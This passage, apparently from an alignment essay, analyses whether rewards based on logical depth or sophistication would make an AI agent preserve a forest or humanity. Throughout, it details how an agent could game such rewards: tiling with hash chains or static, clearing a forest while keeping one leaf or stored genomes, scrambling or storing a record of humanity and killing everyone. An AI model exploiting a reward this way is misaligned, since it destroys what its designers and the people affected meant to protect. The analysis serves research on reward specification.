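The designer can't rely on the gap between several thousand bits for the hash-chain landscape and perhaps 10,000 for the forest, because both figures are upper limits and nobody knows whether the forest comes near its own. The agent also can't raise its score by inventing complicated rules at random, because a short program can choose the rules by coin toss and then apply them, which makes the rules part of the data too.

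### Strings that no simple process is likely to produce

Highly sophisticated strings exist. Researchers in algorithmic statistics, the theory of how well models fit individual strings, call them non-stochastic, meaning they are not typical members of any simple set. The existence proof constructs a string that lies outside every simple set of moderate size, much as Bennett's diagonal argument constructs one that fast programs are unlikely to produce.

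Fewer than 2^300,001 sets of million-bit strings can be described in at most 300,000 bits. Those with at most 2^600,000 members together contain fewer than 2^900,001 strings, so they leave out most of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. Let u be the first omitted string in dictionary order.

A program of little more than 300,000 bits can find u. It contains the program of up to 300,000 bits that runs longest before halting, and uses it as a timer. When the timer stops, every other program within that length that will ever halt has halted, so the list of sets is complete. Any simple set containing u has more than 2^600,000 members, so specifying u's position in it takes more than 600,000 bits, twice the length of u's shortest program. So no model of up to 300,000 bits is good enough, and u has a sophistication of about 300,000 bits.

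Waiting for the timer could take longer than any physical process lasts, and a randomized program is very unlikely to produce u. *Algorithmic statistics* proves that such a program produces a string whose good models all need more than α bits with probability at most about 2^(−α), up to a factor that grows as a power of the string's length. For u, this bound is roughly 2^(−300,000).

According to the mathematician Leonid Levin, this is because such strings contain a great deal of information about which programs halt. For any fixed string v, the chance that a random process outputs something containing d bits of information about v is at most about 2^(−d), because knowing v would make such an output at least 2^d times as probable, and the probabilities given v cannot add up to more than 1. A random process is therefore as unlikely to guess 300,000 bits about halting programs as it is to guess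 any other 300,000 bits.

Even if a natural object were non-stochastic, its best model might reveal little about it. Nikolay Vereshchagin and Alexander Shen's *Algorithmic statistics* gives the example of restoring an old recording by separating the music from the noise. A smallest good model of the recording can consist almost entirely of information about which programs halt, and a different recording can yield the same information. Rewarding sophistication would then mean rewarding facts about computation rather than anything specific to trees or music.

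### Milk in coffee

The physicist Sean Carroll asked why physical systems seem to become more complex and then simpler again, while their entropy only increases. Milk sitting on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is an even mixture of the two, but while they mix, the milk forms intricate tendrils.

In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson considered sophistication as an answer and found that the ordinary version almost never gets large. The starting state, the mixing rule and the number t are enough to describe the set of all possible states after t steps of mixing, so the sophistication almost never exceeds log t plus a constant. The tendrils therefore score low, for the same reason as the forest.

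Aaronson therefore proposed a version with time limits, which he called "complextropy". The complextropy of an n-bit image is the length of the shortest program that runs in about n log n steps and draws random samples from a set containing the image. The image must also look typical of that set to any program with the same time limit. For a million bits, n log n is about 20 million steps.

The definition needs both time limits. If the sampling program had unlimited time, it could simulate the mixing, and the score would return to log t plus a constant. If the limit applied only to the sampling program, the score would probably keep rising after the milk had mixed, because the sampling program could only approximate the right set and a slower program could use the difference to compress the image. Aaronson conjectured that with both limits the score rises and then falls, but did not prove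 it. Epiplexity, a more recent measure, also separates structure from randomness for an observer with limited computing time.

For a structure-preservation reward, the time limits make running time matter again. A process that finishes within the limit still gets a low score, because the sampling program can simulate it. A high score is possible only for slower processes, but the agent can run those too. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, a few lines of code that simulate milk mixing into coffee would score high, and the agent could cover the valley with pictures of the half-mixed milk. A hash chain alone would not score high, because no fast program can distinguish its output from coin tosses, so the output counts as data.

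### Blurring the picture

Carroll preferred coarse-graining, or averaging over small regions so that only large features remain. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* tests this approach on a simulated cup, represented by a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swaps one pair of neighbouring cells with different contents, so two particles never share a cell. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number can share a cell.

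To estimate complexity, the program replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it, labeled each average as mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, and measured the size of the result after compressing it with gzip, a common file compressor. It estimated entropy from the compressed size of the original grid.

In both versions, the entropy estimate rose over time, while the complexity score rose and then fell. The highest entropy grew with the number of cells, but the highest complexity grew only with the width of the grid. Doubling the grid's width and height therefore quadrupled the highest entropy but only doubled the highest complexity.

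Part of the measured complexity was an artifact. In a smooth gradient from cream to coffee, some row always lies on the border between two categories, and tiny fluctuations push its cells back and forth, which makes the file harder to compress. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette switched to seven categories. If a cell was only one category away from the most common category in its row, they changed it to match. The rise and fall in complexity remained in the interacting version but flattened out in the non-interacting one.

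A proof supports the flat curve. When the particles move independently, the average shade of each row depends only on the width of the grid, now written n, and the time t. With large enough averaging squares, the blurred picture almost certainly stays within one shade of this average, and describing it takes only about log n + log t bits. No similar proof shows that the interacting version becomes complex. The size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, and a better compressor might find a shorter description.

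Blurring makes the measure easy to estimate, but someone has to decide which details to blur away. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette defend averaging over nearby cells on the grounds that particles affect their neighbours and observers see large features more easily than small ones. A fixed method of blurring can still miss structure. Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes a structured string and replaces every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10, so that 00110 becomes 0101101001. Every pair contains one 0 and one 1, so averaging over pairs gives ½ everywhere and erases the structure. In the valley, an agent could keep the broad outline of the canopy and replace everything smaller than the averaging square without losing any reward.

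The agent could also use television static again, with larger dots. Random black and white blocks wider than the averaging square remain after the blurring. The correction for border rows does not remove them, because black and white are several categories apart. If the blocks stay the same size, doubling the panel's width and height quadruples the number of random bits that remain but only doubles the coffee automaton's peak, so the blocks score higher on a large enough panel.

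### Depth on the Busy Beaver scale

Aaronson saw no reason to expect logical depth to rise in the coffee cup. Describing the tendrils' boundaries may take many bits, but a program given that description can fill in the milk and coffee quickly. So sophistication, which measures the length of the structured description, seems to differ from depth, which measures computation time.

Yet they nearly coincide when running time is measured on a suitable scale. The Busy Beaver function BB(k) is the longest time that a program of at most k bits can run before halting:

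BB(k) = max { T(p) : |p| ≤ k and p halts }

Busy beaver depth, the variant that nearly eliminated the reward for hash chains in the previous section, uses the inverse of this function to convert running time into program length. Even 10²⁹ steps convert to at most about 97 bits, plus a constant for the counting instructions.

Antunes and colleagues prove that sophistication and busy beaver depth are equal to within a multiple of log |x|, if their margins may differ by a similar amount. Their proof has two halves:

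1. Suppose x has a good model: a program p that halts on every input and outputs x for some input d. The longest time that p takes on any input as long as d can be calculated from p and the length of d. A program only slightly longer than p can therefore run for at least as long as it takes to compute x, so the busy beaver depth cannot be much greater than |p|.
2. Suppose x has a nearly shortest program of k bits and a busy beaver depth of l. List the outputs of all k-bit programs in the order they halt, and insert a marker whenever an l-bit program halts. There are at most 2ˡ markers, and x appears before the last one. The stretch between markers that contains x is a good model. Specifying which stretch it is takes about l bits, so the sophistication cannot be much greater than l.

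By the theorem, an object with sophistication far above the logarithmic error would need a computation too long for any agent or natural process to complete. Sophistication, like busy beaver depth, therefore prevents slow generators from earning high scores, but it also gives the forest too low a score.

Ay and colleagues found a similar result for effective complexity, with a sharp threshold. For most strings, the threshold is about the number of bits needed to write down the string's Kolmogorov complexity, plus a constant. If that complexity is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits. Let f stand for any easily described computable function, even a tower of exponents as high as its input. If a string's effective complexity exceeds the threshold by more than the length of f's description, its logical depth exceeds f of its Kolmogorov complexity. This is because, if the string had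 a short program that finished sooner, the set of all strings with such programs would be a simple model for it, and its effective complexity would be low.

Random strings lie below the threshold, where depth can be small. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth at the threshold to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice. Every object that an agent rewarded for effective complexity could achieve would lie below the threshold.

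### Sophistication with side information

Bédard shows that sophistication and depth may no longer agree, and can differ widely, when the computer is also given another string whose length isn't counted. The counterexample uses antistochastic strings, an extreme kind of non-stochastic string. If such a string has n bits and a Kolmogorov complexity of k, a very short program can recover the whole string from any k of its bits, so Bédard calls these strings holographic.

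Let n be 1,000,000 and k be 800,000, and cut the string into halves x and y of 500,000 bits each. Apart from logarithmic terms, the scores are:

| | Busy beaver depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0 | 0 |
| The pair x and y | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| y when x is free | 800,000 | 300,000 |

Each half looks like coin tosses. Given x, another 300,000 bits are enough to reconstruct y, so the sophistication of y can be no greater than 300,000 bits. But x also contains hidden information about which programs halt. With this information, a 300,000-bit program can run for about as long as an 800,000-bit program could without it, so the depth stays at 800,000.

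Depth also follows a simpler rule for pairs than sophistication does. On the Busy Beaver scale, the depth of x and y together is the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y given x, provided that small changes in the margin do not matter. The rule for sophistication needs a correction for the information x contains about halting. A designer scoring new objects against existing ones therefore cannot treat the two measures as interchangeable.

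Researchers disagree about whether antistochastic strings occur in nature. Levin doubts that the physical world contains objects with much information about which programs halt. Bédard suggests that some apparent noise could consist of pieces of antistochastic strings.

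## Whether rewarding depth protects the original structure

Even if a designer could measure depth exactly and prevent every manufactured substitute, an agent rewarded for depth could keep a small sample of the valley, clear the rest, and lose almost none of its reward. This is possible because a small part of a deep structure can be nearly as deep as the whole.

### One leaf can keep the score

Unlike mass and energy, depth is not additive, so a flask full of bacteria is only slightly deeper than the one bacterium that seeded it. Bennett says in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that even one DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history. Semenov and colleagues quote an early statement of the reason, which is that an extremely long evolutionary process is the most probable explanation of the base sequence of natural DNA. Someone who found one such molecule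 on an otherwise empty planet could infer that history almost as confidently as someone who found a forest.

An inequality limits how much depth the agent can lose. Let A be the forest and B whatever the agent keeps of it. Relative depth, written D(A/B), is the depth of A when the computer receives B as free input. Machta shows for parallel depth that

D(A) ≤ D(B) + D(A/B)

because one way to simulate the forest is to simulate the kept part first and then build the rest from it. By destroying everything except B, the agent therefore loses at most D(A/B). The slow growth law gives a similar bound for Bennett's own measure, with small changes in significance.

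Suppose B is a collection of seeds and other living samples. The forest took 10,000 years to grow from such samples, which took four billion years to evolve. If each year takes about the same number of parallel steps to simulate, the agent loses at most 0.00025% of its depth by clearing the forest.

A single leaf may keep less than that if depth counts serial time. Suppose the forest has 1,000 species whose ancestors separated 100 million years ago, and simulating one lineage for a year takes one unit of time. The shared history takes 3.9 billion units and the separate histories take 100 billion. The leaf's own history takes 4 billion, or about 4% of the total. But species evolve in response to one another, so a simulation of the tree may have to include its pollinators, parasites and competitors. If it does, it computes much of their history too, and the leaf keeps a larger share. The agent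 can avoid the problem by storing all 1,000 genomes. At a billion bits each, they take up 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

The samples don't even have to be alive. When asked about bacteria that had just died, Bennett said they were probably still pretty deep. *Organized Complexity* (Delahaye and Vidal, 2016) makes the same point about a dead human body, because depth reflects an object's causal history and a dead person has had the same history as a living one. An agent rewarded for depth could therefore cut down every tree, store a few logs somewhere dry, and keep its score.

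Bennett also suspects that "not much depth is ever destroyed", since deep objects leave traces in their surroundings. A fire would make the valley shallow only if it removed the seeds, pollen and charcoal as well as the trees. Particular details are much easier to lose. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, estimates that each square metre of the Earth sends about 10³⁰ bits of entropy into space every year, while the rock below it durably records only about 10²² bits. The position of every tree could therefore be lost for good with hardly any change in the valley's depth.

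### Scoring the valley in parts

One possible repair is to divide the valley into regions and score each separately. Vidal and Delahaye describe five ways to combine depths: score everything as a whole, add up the parts, take the lowest score, take the highest, or multiply the scores. They do not pick one, and point out that any measure of value raises the same problem. For example, people who base ethics on happiness have to choose between total and average happiness.

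The table applies these rules to a valley whose three regions are a forest and two gravel pits, using made-up depths. In both alternatives the agent clears the forest. In one it then puts a pattern that takes little computation to generate in every region, and in the other it leaves one leaf in every region.

| Rule | Forest and pits (100, 1, 1) | Cheap patterns (10, 10, 10) | One leaf each (99, 99, 99) |
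|---|---|---|---|
| Whole valley in parallel time, or highest score | 100 | 10 | 99 |
| Sum | 102 | 30 | 297 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 10 | 99 |
| Product | 100 | 1,000 | 970,299 |

Under the last two rules, the agent gains by replacing the forest with easily produced patterns, because the improvement in the gravel pits outweighs the loss of the trees. Adding the scores prevents this but makes the leaves worth almost three times as much as the original valley. The total also depends on how the designer divides the valley. With 300 regions instead of three, the agent can score a hundred times as much from leaves by distributing more of them.

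Dividing the total by the valley's mass would stop the agent from gaining by adding material, but it would make the trees almost irrelevant. By Machta's rough figures, the average over the Sun and the biosphere is a million years, of which the biosphere contributes only a tenth of a year. Soil and bedrock would dominate the valley's average in the same way.

Another repair credits each region A only for D(A/R), the depth it does not share with the rest of the valley, R. A leaf copied from the next region then scores almost nothing, as the designer wants, but so do common living things. If two stands of trees are nearly identical, each is easy to produce from the other, so both score close to zero. Once the agent burns one of them, the other has no near copy and scores its full depth, so the agent can raise its reward by making things rare.

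The designer can remove that incentive by scoring the regions in a fixed order, each relative to those before it. The first stand then earns full credit and the second almost none. Burning the second stand no longer raises the reward, but it barely lowers it either, so the reward still protects only one example of each kind. A different hash chain in every region would earn full credit under either version, because computing one region's chain doesn't help to compute another's.

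### Natural structures that earn little

Some natural structures would get little protection even if the agent had to keep them whole. Old rocks are one example, because a computer can quickly simulate radioactive decay. An atom with a half-life of h years survives for t years with probability 2^(−t/h). A program can calculate this probability once, then use a single random choice for each atom to decide whether it has decayed. Because the program skips the intervening years, simulating a rock that is three billion years old takes no more steps than simulating one that formed last century.

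Delahaye and Vidal trace the difference between rocks and organisms to memory. All hydrogen atoms are alike, as are all water molecules, so none of them carries a record of its past. In their view, the universe gained a reliable way to store the results of earlier computation when life began, and before then such storage was very limited or did not exist.

Other cases are open, such as Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries. Bennett asks whether the spot contains evidence of a complicated past, or whether it is no different in kind from the spot of a century ago. If the evidence disappears as fast as the storm produces it, the spot is only as deep as a short simulation of its recent weather would make it. The same question applies to rivers, dunes and glaciers.

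An agent rewarded for logical depth would have little reason to spare a lifeless glacier. It would even have a reason to leave a beer-can tab on the ice, because the tab, an example from Bennett, could make the glacier nearly as deep as a civilization. Most people who want to protect a glacier would think the tab made it slightly worse.

### Equally deep forests and Earths

Depth also doesn't identify which deep structure the agent has kept. Bennett's replay of the Earth's history uses pseudorandom choices generated from a short seed. Different mutations would spread, and after four billion years the planet would probably have different species, but it would still be about as deep as the real Earth.

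A 256-bit seed allows 2²⁵⁶ different runs. The ones that produce life as rich as ours would have roughly equal depth, so a reward for depth would give the agent no reason to prefer the run that contains oaks, whales and people. Machta's version of depth also doesn't depend on which life-producing run occurred. Machta defines the depth of the biosphere as the time needed to simulate a generic Earth, counting only runs that lead to life, and assumes that such runs are reasonably common.

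Runs differ mostly in what Bennett calls frozen accidents, arbitrary choices that later generations inherited. He considers it reasonably certain that they take up at least several per cent of the coding capacity of natural genomes. They don't add depth, because a program can make such choices at random without running for longer.

No agent has the resources to replay the Earth's history, but it can make a similar exchange with far fewer. All known living things share a common ancestor, so the weeds in a car park have as long an evolutionary history as the trees in an ancient wood. An agent could replace a rainforest with a plantation of a single imported species and lose little depth, at least if depth is measured in parallel time. In serial time, the loss would depend on how much of the rainforest species' histories the plantation's history required.

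### Bennett's proposal for ethics

Bennett's 1988 paper, quoted in *Algorithmic statistics*, already proposes depth as a formal measure of a message's value, defined as the work its originator plausibly did and its receiver no longer has to repeat. A book of logarithms saves its reader a great deal of calculation. A book of coin tosses saves none, and neither does a second copy of the logarithms for a reader who already has the first.

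In his 2013 talk he extended the idea to ethics. He wanted a standard of good and evil that depended less on human interests, and he rejected the rule that natural things are good and artificial things bad, since people and everything they make are also products of nature. He suggested valuing whatever is complex, or hard to replace. A good deed would then add to the complexity of the universe by building something hard to replace.

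However, a complex thing can be easy to replace. A bacterium in a full flask is complex, but its neighbours can replace it within the hour. Bennett's examples rely mainly on the difficulty of replacement. He says destroying the last copy of a good book or the last member of a species or culture is especially bad, because the complex information in it exists nowhere else. By contrast, he expects that even a major asteroid impact would probably leave some copies of Shakespeare, the human genome and the Model T Ford.

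He raised two problems himself. One is that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He suggested that averaging over its consequences might answer this. The bombing of Hiroshima destroyed private thoughts, social relationships and some artifacts so completely that nobody could recover them, even in principle, from the rubble or the survivors' memories. This answer works only if we count what was unique to the people who died. Total depth would barely change, because the rest of the world still contained evidence of nearly the same biological and cultural history.

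The other problem is that many copies of a good book are worth little more than one, but most people want to say that many happy lives are worth much more than one. Bennett replied that people's experiences hardly overlap, so people are not copies of each other. Someone in the audience asked why the same is not true of trees. If it were, beavers would do great evil even when many trees of the same species survive. Bennett guessed that individuality of experience fades out somewhere between humans and bacteria.

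Whether the valley's 10,000 oaks count as 10,000 losses or as one depends on that guess. Depth measures computation, not experience, so it does not provide the answer. Bennett ended the talk by saying that an ethics based on mathematics is possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people.

### Vidal and Delahaye's three imperatives

Vidal and Delahaye developed the idea into a full ethical proposal. They wanted a standard that any agent, including software and extraterrestrials, could use to assign value to any physical object. They rejected measures based on energy. The rate of energy flow per unit of mass gives a painting no value because no energy flows through it. Counting the solar energy that went into making an object would give an aluminium ingot a high value, although it has little structure. They also rejected meaning because it is hard to define.

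Depth appealed to them because it favors short explanations, as science does, and gives more value to things that would take longer to rebuild. They define it as the running time of the shortest program, a version that Bennett considered and rejected as unstable. Their argument would work equally well with his final definition.

From this they derive three imperatives:

1. Preserve organized complexity, for example by protecting species, monuments and libraries and by backing up data.
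2. Augment it by creating new works, theories and structures.
3. Recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a piece works at level 0, recording it is level 1, and funding a library to keep the recording is level 2. Supporting a government that pays for libraries is level 3.

The third imperative partly addresses the problem of shallow natural objects. Vidal and Delahaye say that people should take care of the Earth's climate, although it is not alive, because living complexity depends on it. The same reasoning would protect a glacier that feeds a river. But this kind of reward requires predicting which things support which others, and an agent could use such predictions to justify clearing the forest, for example because the timber might pay for a library.

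### Copies and erasures

Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that destruction is a difficult subject for their ethics. They consider erasing a few of many copies less serious because it hardly changes the complexity of the whole. For example, destroying one of 100 copies of a book is not as bad as destroying the last copy. By the same reasoning, they give more weight to a member of an endangered species than to a member of a species with millions.

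They give two reasons to keep copies anyway. If every component matters separately, erasing a copy makes one component poorer even when the whole stays the same. Copies also help people build new things, as books do when many libraries hold them. A designer who wanted to protect all the oaks could use either reason, but would have to add it to the depth measure as a separate rule.

Two of Vidal and Delahaye's exceptions would be risky if a capable agent applied them. The first is that preserving a function can sometimes be enough. Few people miss vacuum-tube computers, for example, because modern ones do the same work. But an agent could argue that a seawall performs the function of a mangrove swamp. The second exception is for things that are easy to rebuild. Large tables of prime numbers were worth publishing in the nineteenth century, but modern algorithms generate primes so quickly that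 storing the tables now wastes space. As an agent becomes more capable, it can rebuild more things, so it would have more reason to delete them.

Vidal and Delahaye conclude that a precise measure of value still does not lead to simple decisions about what to erase.

### Objections and replies

Zenil grants that depth is a sounder basis for ethics than entropy and that it may explain why people value museums and space exploration, but he doubts that it can tell anyone what to do. Since nobody can calculate depth in general, he expects an ethics based on it to lead to inaction. Vidal and Delahaye reply that uncomputability is not a fundamental obstacle, because people already use approximations of Kolmogorov complexity for practical tasks such as filtering spam.

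Even an exact depth value would not answer Zenil's other objections. He says the approach offers little guidance on giving to charity or torturing an animal, and that killing a neighbour may or may not increase depth. Vidal and Delahaye call killing a person bad because each person is a unique and very deep structure. Which side is right depends on how one combines the scores. If one measures the depth of the whole, one death among billions barely changes it, as Zenil's objection suggests, but a rule that scores each person separately counts that death as a large loss.

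Separate scores also create a difficulty. Vidal and Delahaye admit that a strict application seems to give a genius more value than an average person. They prefer equal rights for everyone because they think anything else would cause serious social and political problems. That position is reasonable, but it rests on their political judgement rather than on people's depth.

Zenil also objects that a defender can answer almost any counterexample by claiming that depth will rise later in some unforeseeable way, which he compares to religious appeals to a hidden plan. Vidal and Delahaye concede that it is very hard to foresee which actions will increase complexity, but respond that every ethics that judges actions by their consequences needs good models of the future. Their response explains the uncertainty but does not stop an agent from exploiting it. Zenil adds that humans could become irrelevant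 if machines learned to increase depth more efficiently. He similarly objects that Bitcoin mining would count as good because it raises the measure, even though the increase does not benefit people.

He would keep depth as a general guide to long-term direction and, for immediate decisions, use rules that people can apply directly, such as reducing unnecessary suffering. Rewarding depth could then encourage an agent to support science or archives, but separate rules would have to protect the forest.

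Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, shares Vidal and Delahaye's aim of preserving complexity but rejects depth as the way to recognise it. One of Solis's objections is that a microprocessor counts as complex only if its depth includes that of the people who designed it, which could make every artifact more complex than its makers. The slow growth law limits that excess to roughly the time it took to design and build the chip, which weakens the objection. An artifact can still inherit most of its depth from its makers, as the beer-can tab does.

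Solis identifies complex systems by what they do. They consist of many interacting parts without central control, need a flow of energy, organize and regulate themselves, and behave in ways that are hard to predict from the parts. Living systems also adapt. The forest meets these criteria, while panels, dead logs and a memory card full of genomes do not.

Bennett had considered criteria of this kind and set them aside, because a dead body, a book or a fossil is plainly complex even though it does nothing. Excluding dead logs is an advantage for a reward meant to protect a living forest. But the plantation of imported trees and the rainforest would both qualify, and the criteria do not measure how much either is worth. Solis doubts that any existing metric could compare the complexity of New York City with that of a temperate rainforest, so a designer would have to set the values by hand.

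## Measuring depth relative to a record of what already exists

A reward for depth does not favor the real valley over a different one with an equally long history. A designer could try to fix this by giving the computer a record of the real valley and measuring how much computation the record saves. A future that builds on the valley would be quick to compute from the record, while an unrelated one would take as long as it would without the record. In 2014 a user of the forum LessWrong proposed a goal of this kind for preserving humanity, and other users soon found ways to satisfy it without preserving much.

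### Relative depth

For relative depth, D(x/y), where y is free input, the definition of depth in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* changes in two places. The program p now has y as a second input, and K(p/y), the length of the shortest program that outputs p when given y, replaces K(p):

Dₛ(x/y) = min { T(p) : U(p, y) = x and |p| − K(p/y) < s }

If y is a copy of x, the relative depth is only the time needed to copy it. If y is an earlier stage of the computation that leads to x, only the remaining steps count toward the relative depth. If y has nothing to do with x, it saves no time, and the relative depth is the same as the depth of x without y.

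Free input can also make an object deeper. In the earlier example of two shallow strings that form a deep pair, one string, r, records coin tosses, and the other, here called z, marks where r differs from a deep string x. Suppose each string has a million bits, and x has a 5,000-bit program that needs 10¹² steps. By itself, z is only about a million steps deep, the time needed to print it. But with r as free input, a program of little more than 5,000 bits can compute x and compare it with r to get z. The million-bit print program is then compressible by about 995,000 bits, so it no longer counts as a plausible history. This makes z about 10¹² steps deep relative to r, and r is equally deep relative to z.

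### Two formulas for preserving humanity

The proposals came from sbenthall, whose replies to critics appear in *All of sbenthall's Comments + Replies*. They concern a "supercontroller", a machine arbitrarily good at achieving whatever objective its designers give it. sbenthall had the modest goal of finding an objective that keeps humanity in existence, even if it does not produce an ideal world. The objective was deliberately impossible to compute, because sbenthall wanted to settle what to aim for before working on safe approximations.

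Let u be a description of the universe at some future time, and h a record of humanity when the machine starts. The record could include DNA, the wiring of brains, culture, technology and perhaps all of recorded history. The original post, *Proposal*, suggested maximizing the ratio

D(u/h) / D(u)

The user hairyfigment asked whether D(u/h) would be infinite if something happened that nobody could predict from h, such as an astronomical event missing from the record. D(u/h) would still be finite, because the program can contain the missing facts as data, just as a program that outputs a sequence of coin tosses can contain the tosses.

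An example shows a more serious fault in the ratio. Suppose h is 100 units deep. In future Q, the processes that produced humanity continue for another 50 units. In future R, the machine erases humanity and runs an unrelated computation until the universe is as deep as in Q.

| Quantity | Q: humanity continues | R: humanity overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| D(u) | 150 | 150 |
| D(u/h) | 50 | 150 |
| D(u/h) / D(u) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
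| (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u) | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| D(u) − D(u/h) | 100 | 0 |

The ratio favors R. When proposing it, sbenthall had expected it to penalize computation that made no use of human history, but h does not shorten such computation, so its relative depth is as high as possible. While answering a critic, sbenthall wrote out how the depths should compare, saw that the formula was wrong, and tried the version in the fourth row, which also favors R. Minimizing D(u/h) alone would favor flattening the world into something trivial. Then sbenthall arrived at the difference in the last row and called it "like the opposite of what I originally proposed".

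The follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, defends the difference with a similar comparison. In its version of R, geometric crystals cover the Earth and use sunlight to make grey goo, which spreads through the galaxy. The post compares Q and R at moments when they are equally deep, so only D(u/h) can separate them. The quickest way to compute Q is to resume human processes where h ends, but h does not help compute R.

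One reader objected that humanity would have built the machine that made the crystals, so human history would still be part of their origin. sbenthall replied that this matters only if the most efficient route to the crystals includes humanity. That is correct under the definition, but the comparison then depends on the crystals preserving almost no evidence of h. If they preserve enough, R also scores well.

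### Deep results that look like noise

The user Manfred asked why a high-scoring future should contain living people, since the machine could overwrite a brain with a program for solving logic puzzles, or make its neurons fire in a pattern that lists how long various programs run. The reply was that such computations raise D(u), the denominator, but also raise D(u/h) by nearly the same amount, so the ratio stays close to 1, as it does for R.

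Manfred also imagined people trained to act as parts of a giant computer. In the discussion of *Proposal*, sbenthall contrasted this with a "Montessori World" in which everyone makes art about the human condition, and argued that only the art would use humanity as more than machinery. Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth. The formula does not settle this in sbenthall's favor, because it has no term for whether the people inside a computation enjoy it or contribute anything of themselves.

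Manfred's general method for breaking the ratio was to hide deep results in small changes to human-shaped objects. Someone with the original blueprint could subtract it and find the results, but everyone else would see noise. Similarly, a spy can encrypt a deep message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, so that it looks like coin tosses to an enemy without the key.

This is the same construction as x, r and z, with r as the key. If h contains r, an agent can display z and get a ratio of about 10¹²/10⁶, or one million, although the ratio was supposed to stay between 0 and 1. In reply, sbenthall argued that an incompressible, shallow string cannot change the depth of anything when it is supplied as free input, and that h is different because it is deep. The strings r and z are a counterexample to the first claim. The distinction between deep and shallow strings does not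 help either, because a deep record can still contain long stretches of accidental detail that would serve as a key, such as the neutral mutations in billions of genomes.

Taking the difference does stop this trick. For z, D(u) − D(u/h) is about a million minus a trillion, so an agent that hides deep results this way gets a large negative score.

### The score stops rising at the depth of the record

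Unfortunately, an agent can also earn the highest possible difference by keeping a file. The inequality that limited how much depth an agent could lose by clearing a forest applies here too. Apart from small changes in significance,

D(u) ≤ D(h) + D(u/h), and therefore D(u) − D(u/h) ≤ D(h)

In the example, the limit is 100. Future Q reaches it, but so does a universe that contains only a stored copy of h, because the copy is 100 units deep by itself and takes almost no time to produce from h. Another 50 units of human history add 50 to both terms, so the additions cancel out. The post argues that the universe should become deeper as time passes, but its formula doesn't reward this added depth once the record is preserved.

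The user passive_fist had suggested something similar in response to the original proposal, that the machines might scan everyone's brain, put the data on a hard drive in a secure building, kill everyone and start again. In reply, sbenthall argued that starting again would waste the work humanity had already done, but accepted storage until some later time as a kind of cryogenic freezing that "still qualifies as maintaining human existence". However, the difference doesn't require that the storage ever end.

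A similar case appears in the comments on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*. A reader proposed putting people in stasis pods and then superheating the Moon to increase D(u) cheaply. The author correctly answered that heat raises entropy, which is different from depth, and then strengthened the objection: the machine could freeze humanity and make "fractal grey goo". Ordinary fractals are shallow, so the goo would have to run a slow computation, but an unlimited machine could arrange that. The author estimated D(u/h) for this future at about D(u) − D(h) and left open whether the objection succeeded. Substituting the estimate into the formula gives

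D(u) − (D(u) − D(h)) = D(h)

This equals the score for the future in which people go on living. The goo earns nothing extra, but neither do the people.

The result changes if depth counts parallel time instead of serial time. Suppose the goo is 1,000 units deep and independent of the 100-unit record. In serial time their depths add, so D(u) is 1,100, D(u/h) is 1,000 and the difference is still 100. In parallel time D(u) and D(u/h) are both 1,000, the depth of the goo, so the difference is zero. The agent would then avoid making goo, but it would also have a reason to destroy any independent civilization deeper than humanity. In the original post, sbenthall had already worried that the ratio might encourage needless militancy against extraterrestrial life.

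### Scrambling the record

The objection best known among the discussion's critics was that the machine would apply something like an iterated hash to h and fill the universe with copies of the result. Another commenter compared this to key-stretching, which slows password guessing by hashing each password many times. The output is much easier to compute with h than without it, even though the hashing makes no use of anything interesting in h.

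The author replied in *All of sbenthall's Comments + Replies* that much depends on whether the hashed value is algorithmically random (incompressible). If so, it is shallow and earns little. The author also replied that hashing once and tiling would limit the universe to a finite depth.

To test the objection, let h be a record of a million bits with a Kolmogorov complexity of 600,000 bits and a depth of 10¹² steps. Let F be a short scrambling program that another short program, G, can reverse. A standard cipher with a fixed, publicly known key is one example. The agent replaces everything with u = F(h). Since F turns h into u, and G turns u back into h, the slow growth law gives two bounds:

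D(u/h) ≤ running time of F

D(u) ≥ D(h) − running time of G

The significance levels shift only by about the lengths of the two programs. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives

D(u) − D(u/h) ≥ D(h) − running time of F − running time of G

If each program takes 100 steps per bit, the two running times total 2 × 10⁸ steps. The scrambled record then scores at least 99.98% of the highest possible value, even though nothing in it resembles a person.

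The reply about randomness fails in this case because a short program that scrambles a record reversibly cannot make a compressible record incompressible. To an ordinary viewer, u looks like television static, but a program can produce it from the 600,000-bit description of h and a few thousand bits of instructions for F. So u is compressible by nearly 400,000 bits, and the print program is a poor explanation of it.

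The reply works against an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, whose 256-bit output is far too short to contain evidence of the record it came from. Tiling the universe with copies of that output adds no evidence. So the objection succeeds only if the scrambled version keeps the information in h. The reply about finite depth fails in either case, because every possible future has the same limit, D(h). More rounds of hashing would not help the agent, since each round adds about as much to D(u/h) as it can add to D(u).

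A related objection was that physics and brains are inefficient computers, so the shortest computation from the present to a given future would probably use neither. In *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, sbenthall suggested measuring depth on a universal machine that simulates physics, and doubted that anything built within physics could outrun it. But an ordinary laptop can predict an eclipse a century ahead in less than a second, and a simulated universe could contain that laptop too.

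### Averaging over programs

The fastest plausible program might preserve something inessential about humanity. To guard against this, the follow-up post proposes D*, a weighted average of the running times of all programs for u, with weights that depend on the programs' complexity. The author hoped the revised objective, D*(u) − D*(u/h), would favor futures that continue any worthwhile process already under way, such as humanity working out its own values.

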